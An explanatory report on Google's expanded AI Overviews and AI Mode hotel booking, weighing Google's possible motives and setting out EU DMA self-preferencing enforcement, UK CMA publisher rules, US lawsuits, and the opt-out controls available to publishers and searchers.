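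Expanded AI Overviews also fit this explanation. Few businesses are likely to bid on a word like "algorithmic", so Google has little to gain from ads on that search. But people can easily ask a chatbot that kind of question instead, and the "Ask anything" box lets them continue the conversation with Google.

The argument that Google is acting defensively has gaps. Searches are growing faster than they have for years, so Google is not visibly losing users. Expedia's chief executive said in November that AI agents had yet to change customers' booking decisions. Google may be acting before the damage appears. But the Universal Commerce Protocol is also open to other AI services, so a hotel that connects to Google through it could become easier to book through rivals too. If Google only wanted to keep rivals out, it would probably have built a closed system.

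The third possibility is that Google expects to make more money from the new format, through ads or transaction charges. Google's quick addition of ads to AI Mode supports this, as does Alphabet's reported plan to bring AI agents to Search next and earn money from them later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

But this doesn't explain the timing well if Google wanted the money soon, because it expanded answers to definition searches, which probably attract few ads, and launched hotel booking without paid placement. Growth is more plausible as a long-term aim. Fox said in December that Google is putting adoption ahead of immediate income, and Farago said much the same about travel booking a year earlier.

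Google could want a booking button to save travellers time, keep them from switching to ChatGPT, and give it somewhere to sell ads in 2027. It has publicly given only the first of these reasons for the August changes. The other two are inferred from timing and from Google's finances. Most likely, Google wants to keep people from moving to other assistants and expects advertising income to follow, but nothing it has published confirms this.

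### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence of Google's motives would come from cases where serving users and keeping them on its pages require different decisions. If Google's tests showed that people were happier with a short definition but asked more questions after a long one, a company that put service first would go back to the short one. If Google published satisfaction results for each kind of search, outsiders could check whether it chose the version users preferred.

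Google's next expansion of AI Overviews would also help show its motive. If they spread to how-to questions and other topics that people often take to chatbots but that carry few ads, defence against chatbots would look more likely. If they spread mainly to product searches and bring new ad positions, advertising would look more likely. Either pattern would also fit the aim of better service if people found the longer answers more helpful.

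The missing AI Mode buttons in the autumn could have been a test of this kind. If Google had removed the button widely because ordinary searches earned more, it would clearly have been putting short-term revenue first. But one screenshot is much too little to show a change of plan. A user, Len Raleigh, posted it two days after Schindler's remark about lower earnings, and it showed a search box without the button. Rijo notes that Raleigh still had AI Mode in other sessions and that Google was extending AI Mode ads to more countries that same week.

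For hotels, the booking terms will be better evidence of Google's motive than the number of bookings. If Google introduces a commission or sells the top position once travellers depend on the button, that would suggest it wants income from transactions, especially if cheaper offers also become harder to find. If it keeps the button free for years despite losing paid clicks, defence or service would be a better explanation. Internal documents from before August that set out what Google expected to gain or lose would be more direct evidence than either pattern.

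## What do regulators require, and what choices do publishers and searchers have?

The European Union has fined Google for favouring its own services, including hotel results, and the United Kingdom requires Google to let websites keep their content out of AI answers. Neither measure limits how long an AI Overview can be or how high on the page Google can place it. Websites can now withdraw their content from AI Overviews, but Google can still show an overview above their links.

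### The European decision on Google's own services

Self-preferencing means a platform favours its own services over competing ones. Suppose someone searches for hotels in Porto. If Google puts its own hotel map at the top, with prices and date filters, and shows Trivago as a plain link underneath, many people will use Google's tool even if Trivago's is better.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms, bans this practice in search rankings. Google Search has had to comply since 7 March 2024. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, decided that it had not complied. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million of the total was for self-preferencing in Search, and the rest was for restrictions in the Google Play app store.

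The announcement names shopping, hotels, transport and sports results. The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also covers Google Maps, translation and games. PPC Land counts nine services in all and reports that, for each one, the Commission asked whether Google was offering a service distinct from its search engine, whether other companies offered something similar, and whether Google gave its own version more prominence.

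On the hotel results page, people could set dates and the number of guests, filter the hotels, move around a map and compare up to four offers. The Commission concluded that these functions went beyond searching the web. Alphabet replied that the law lets a search engine present results in any format, and that the Commission needed evidence of how people use the hotel results. The Commission said it could judge the purpose of a service from its functions, and that the DMA did not require it to prove harm to competitors or users.

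The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover, far below the legal maximum of 10%. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 figures, that is about €49 million a day, so penalties at the maximum rate would exceed the fine within ten days.

The Commission let Google comply either by giving competing services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence from its own services.

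### What Google changed in September

Google introduced new results pages in the European Economic Area (EEA) on 8 September. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026) explains that searches for hotels, flights, long-distance trains or buses, and products can now show a box for comparison sites and online travel agencies. The top-ranked company's offers are open by default, and clicks lead to its website. Hotels and airlines get a separate box, which appears only when the first one does.

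According to Foo's Reuters report, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, Google also removed real-time prices from hotel and airline listings. Someone looking for a room in Porto might therefore see Booking.com's price before the hotel's own. If they book through Booking.com, the hotel pays commission.

Google strongly objects to the result. Nick Fox said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and favour intermediaries over local businesses. Google told Reuters it had tested the design on millions of Europeans, many of whom were dissatisfied because they had to retype their searches. It also said earlier DMA changes had reduced free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

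*Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind Google's warning comes from Google. There is some outside evidence for the earlier loss, however. PPC Land reports that Mirai, a hotel-technology company, found a 30% drop in clicks and a 36% drop in direct bookings for hotels in the regions covered by the DMA, compared with other markets. Mirai has an interest in direct bookings, and its research doesn't measure the September design.

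The losses also don't show that the law required this particular page. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the DMA forces the company "to strip away real-time search features", according to Fortune (2026). But PPC Land notes that the July decision orders equal treatment, not the removal of any feature. Google could in principle show live prices from hotels and comparison sites with equal prominence, although that may be harder to build and less attractive to Google.

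Among the affected businesses, comparison sites want people to visit them, while hotels and airlines want people to book directly. Rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), but said that "how compliance will work in practice" was still unresolved.

When Google introduced the new pages, the Commission had called the earlier tests "substantial progress" but had not said whether the new pages complied. Later that month, Google appealed a different DMA decision, which requires it to share search data with rivals (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

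### Are AI Overviews and AI Mode covered?

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The European Commission said only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both features and that discussions would continue, but it gave no timetable.

The Commission's reasoning could fairly easily apply to hotel booking in AI Mode. Travellers can compare hotels and pay for a room there, and much of the price data comes from sellers instead of ordinary web pages. According to PPC Land, the Commission also objected that Google, without justification, made competitors become its business partners to get equal prominence. In AI Mode, the "Continue on Google" button appears only beside sellers that have connected their systems to Google's. Google could reasonably defend the button by answering that nobody can complete a booking without some connection. That would be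 a weaker defence of the November pop-up that reportedly covered a hotel's cheaper offer.

An AI Overview that defines "algorithmic" is a harder case because it draws mainly on pages from Google's search index, and explaining a word is closer to what a search engine does than selling a hotel room is. In a surgeon's case about an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product, PPC Land reports. The court dismissed the surgeon's claim but accepted that Google can be liable for false information in these summaries. It is still unclear whether an AI Overview is a separate service under the DMA.

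### Which European travel limits has Google explained?

Google says in *New competition rules come with trade-offs* that it had to remove features for flights, hotels and local businesses from ordinary search results in Europe because of the DMA. It can no longer show its full display of airlines, flight times and prices there. PhocusWire reports that Google has also removed vacation rentals from European search results, and that Fox criticised the changes in the same words he used to Reuters. Rental listings can still appear in Google Maps and on Google's separate hotel site.

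Google has not said why some AI Mode features are missing in the EEA. It excluded the region from flight price alerts and didn't specify which points-price features were unavailable there. The DMA is a likely reason for excluding the alerts, because they bring Google's own flight service into Search, but privacy rules or a staged launch could also explain it.

The absence of hotel booking in Europe is weaker evidence of a legal obstacle, because the feature launched only in the United States and travellers in Japan couldn't use it either. Google's launch announcement did not mention Europe, give a date for other countries, or explain how the booking button would fit with the DMA.

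### The European inquiry into publishers' content

On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened a separate inquiry into whether Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a realistic way to refuse. According to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade article on the UK measures, the inquiry also covers the use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI.

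The case falls under the EU's general competition rules, so the Commission would have to show that Google abused a dominant position. Opening the inquiry did not mean the Commission had reached that conclusion. Google responded that the case risked holding back innovation in a very competitive market.

Google has since begun to let websites opt out of its AI search features, which could address part of the Commission's concern. It wouldn't settle whether Google should have paid for content it used earlier, or whether publishers can afford to opt out.

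### What the United Kingdom requires

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than other regulators in giving publishers control. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status", which allows it to set rules for Google's conduct in search. On 3 June 2026, it imposed the rules described in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) requires Google to let publishers keep their search content out of its generative AI, and forbids it from lowering the ranking of those that do. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA added a ban on retaliation because publishers feared that Google might accept their choice in the UK but lower their ranking elsewhere.

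Publishers wanted to choose, page by page, whether Google could summarise their content. A newspaper might allow summaries of its opening hours but not its investigations. Google argued that this would require it to visit pages repeatedly and could confuse users. The CMA found no evidence that Google would need to visit pages more often. Google later said it could build the page-level controls in nine months, and they are due by March 2027.

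Many publishers also wanted separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that the two were becoming a single experience. The CMA decided that one control was enough and that more could make the system too complicated. A publisher therefore can't use this control to opt out of the expanded AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode.

The rules also require Google to report how often people see and click a publisher's links in AI features. The CMA told Google to label these visits so publishers can recognise them in their own records. A newspaper could then check whether visitors from an AI Overview subscribe more often than other visitors, without relying on Google's definition of a "quality click". Google added click figures to Search Console on 1 December, and most of the reporting obligations were due to start that month.

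Finally, Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. The CMA originally proposed crediting any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped the phrase after Google argued that the company might have to display dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA also dropped a proposal for Google to publish factual accuracy scores, because rivals would not have to publish theirs. Google must still explain how it checks accuracy.

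The CMA has not required Google to pay publishers, but it said it would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. Under another requirement from June, Google must rank organic results objectively (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*).

### Lawsuits in the United States

American publishers have challenged Google under competition law. Chegg, which sells study help, sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued that September. Both argue that Google has used its power in search to obtain content for AI answers. A website needs Google to read its pages so that people can find it, but Google then uses those pages to write summaries that compete with the site.

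Penske said AI Overviews appeared on about 20% of the Google searches that linked to its sites, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. These are a plaintiff's figures, and the fall in income could have several causes. Google called Penske's claims meritless and said AI Overviews lead people to use Search more and give websites new opportunities to be discovered. In response to Chegg, it said AI Overviews send visitors to a greater variety of sites.

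Google's new opt-out may weaken the argument that publishers still have no choice. But in 2025, Google made sites give up the extract under their ordinary search links if they wanted to keep their text out of AI Overviews, and the new opt-out doesn't change that.

The US government's own case concerned competition between search engines. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had argued that people used it because it was the best search engine. In September 2025, Mehta restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He also declined to order the publisher opt-out that the government had requested.

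Agarwal and Sen say their experiment can't show whether Google's use of publishers' pages is fair under copyright law, but their finding that AI Overviews replace visits could matter if a court considers the effect on a publisher's market.

### What a publisher can block today

Publishers now have several controls, and they do different things:

| Control | What it blocks | What the publisher gives up |
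|---|---|---|
| "Noindex" tag on a page | The page's appearance in Google Search, including AI features | All visits to that page from Google Search |
| "Nosnippet" tag on a page | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews | The extract under its ordinary search link |
| Google-Extended | Use of the site to train certain Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini app | Possible links in the Gemini app, but no place in Search |
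| Search generative AI setting | Links and content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google Discover | Visits from those features |

Google Discover is Google's personalised feed of articles. The last control is new. It is part of Search Console, and PPC Land reports that all sites are included by default. A publisher that wants to leave has to:

1. Open the settings in Search Console and find "Search generative AI". Google is still introducing it gradually, so some owners may not have it.
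2. Choose to exclude the property, which usually means the whole website. Until page-level controls arrive, a newspaper can't use this setting to protect only its investigations.
3. Wait for Google to process the change. This generally takes a few days, and the content should then disappear within another day or two.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites which opt out will get no traffic from the AI features, and that the choice won't affect their ranking elsewhere in Search. Opting out doesn't affect advertisements or product listings either.

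Excluding a site also doesn't control whether Google uses its content for training. For that, the publisher needs Google-Extended, which only affects future training. PPC Land reports that Google told the CMA it could not remove content it had already added to its models.

News sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may also lose some visibility in Top Stories, Google's box of news headlines. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that Google sometimes places this box inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, tracked US trending-news results and found this in 15.5% of those that contained Top Stories. Its founder, John Shehata, thinks excluded sites will probably disappear from those boxes. Google doesn't say on its help page whether they will.

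### Why opting out may not bring visitors back

If a dictionary opts out, the link to its entry for "algorithmic" stays in the organic results, but Google can still write a definition using other dictionaries. That definition takes up the same space and gives readers the same reason not to click.

The gardening site in the earlier example got 40 visits through its organic link and 24 through links in AI Overviews. If it opts out, it loses those 24. Even if a third of those visitors use its organic link instead, its total falls from 64 visits to 48.

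A site could do better if it has content that Google can't get elsewhere. Without that content, the AI Overview might be too poor to satisfy readers, or Google might not show one. This is more likely for exclusive local reporting than for the definition of a common word.

If every dictionary opted out together, Google would have fewer sources. But any dictionary that stayed in could get all the links, so each has a reason to stay. Google might also be able to define the word without any of them, if the model's answers sometimes come from its training, as Agnoli and colleagues suspect. The CMA's rules also allow Google to obtain excluded content from open-source datasets.

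Spencer Cohen of the University of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue that this kind of opt-out would not protect publishers' businesses or give them a meaningful choice. Davies worked at Google until 2022. Several publishers similarly told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave.

The CMA responds that the right to refuse improves a publisher's bargaining position, because Google has to offer something to keep using the content. That is plausible for a large news group, but Google has little reason to negotiate with one small dictionary when it can use another.

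### Payment, clearer links and limits on placement

Payment could help publishers even if people continue to read the answer on Google, but the right price is hard to set. Suppose a dictionary loses 40 visits because of the longer answer, and each visit would have earned two cents in advertising. A payment of 80 cents would replace the lost advertising revenue. But if one visitor in 500 would have bought a $50 subscription, the dictionary has lost another $4 on average.

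Agarwal and Sen therefore see payment for each citation as only a partial remedy. They also warn that publishers could become dependent on Google, and that large companies would probably negotiate better deals than small ones. One respondent to the CMA called for compulsory licensing, arguing that publishers' existing right in Europe to demand payment had done little to overcome Google's bargaining power.

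Clearer links would bring people to the publisher's own site, where it can sell subscriptions and get to know its readers. But few people use the links now. If the links brought 8% of the clicks on searches with an AI Overview, they accounted for about 30 visits per 1,000 searches in the experiment, compared with about 230 lost. Doubling the visits from these links would recover only 13% of the loss, and Google would have to increase them almost ninefold to recover all of it.

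Limits on placement would address the cause of the lost visits more directly. In the experiment, almost all of the loss occurred where the AI Overview came first on the page. A regulator could require Google to put some organic results above the AI Overview, or to show only a few lines of it until the user asks for more. The second rule would reverse the August expansion with little inconvenience to searchers, since they could still get the full answer with one click.

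No measure described here imposes either rule, and there are reasons for caution. The experiment can't show how many visits a lower position would restore. Regulators would also have to decide which searches a rule covered, since someone asking what to do about a poisoning should probably see the advice immediately. The CMA was reluctant to prescribe even the design of source links, because doing so could make the page worse or hinder new ideas.

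A limit on length seems the best of these remedies for the problem created by expanded AI Overviews, though it would be worth testing before making it permanent. Payment makes more sense where people prefer to read the answer on Google but publishers still pay to produce the information. An opt-out is useful mainly for publishers that object to Google's use of their work or have enough bargaining power to get something in return.

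### What searchers can do

Google has no setting that permanently turns off AI Overviews, so the simplest way to avoid them is the "Web" filter. After searching, the user selects "Web" from the row of options near the top of the page, where it is sometimes under "More". The user has to select it again for each new search.

Some people set their browser to add "udm=14" to Google searches, which applies the filter automatically. Browser extensions can also hide AI Overviews, as the one in the experiment did. Extensions may stop working when Google changes the page, and users have to trust their makers with access to their browsing.

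The Web filter removes useful features along with the AI answer. A search for hotels in Porto, for example, loses its map and price comparisons, so the filter may be better for looking up definitions than for planning travel. People who want to avoid AI Mode can also type their next question into the ordinary search box instead of the "Ask anything" box.

The UK publisher rules don't let searchers turn off AI answers. They give searchers clear attribution and access to the sources, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Another CMA proposal, *Google's general search services* (2026), concerns user choice. The CMA's earlier plans for this involved screens that help people choose a search engine, not a setting for AI answers within Google. On 26 October, the CMA published the responses to its latest consultation and was still analysing them.
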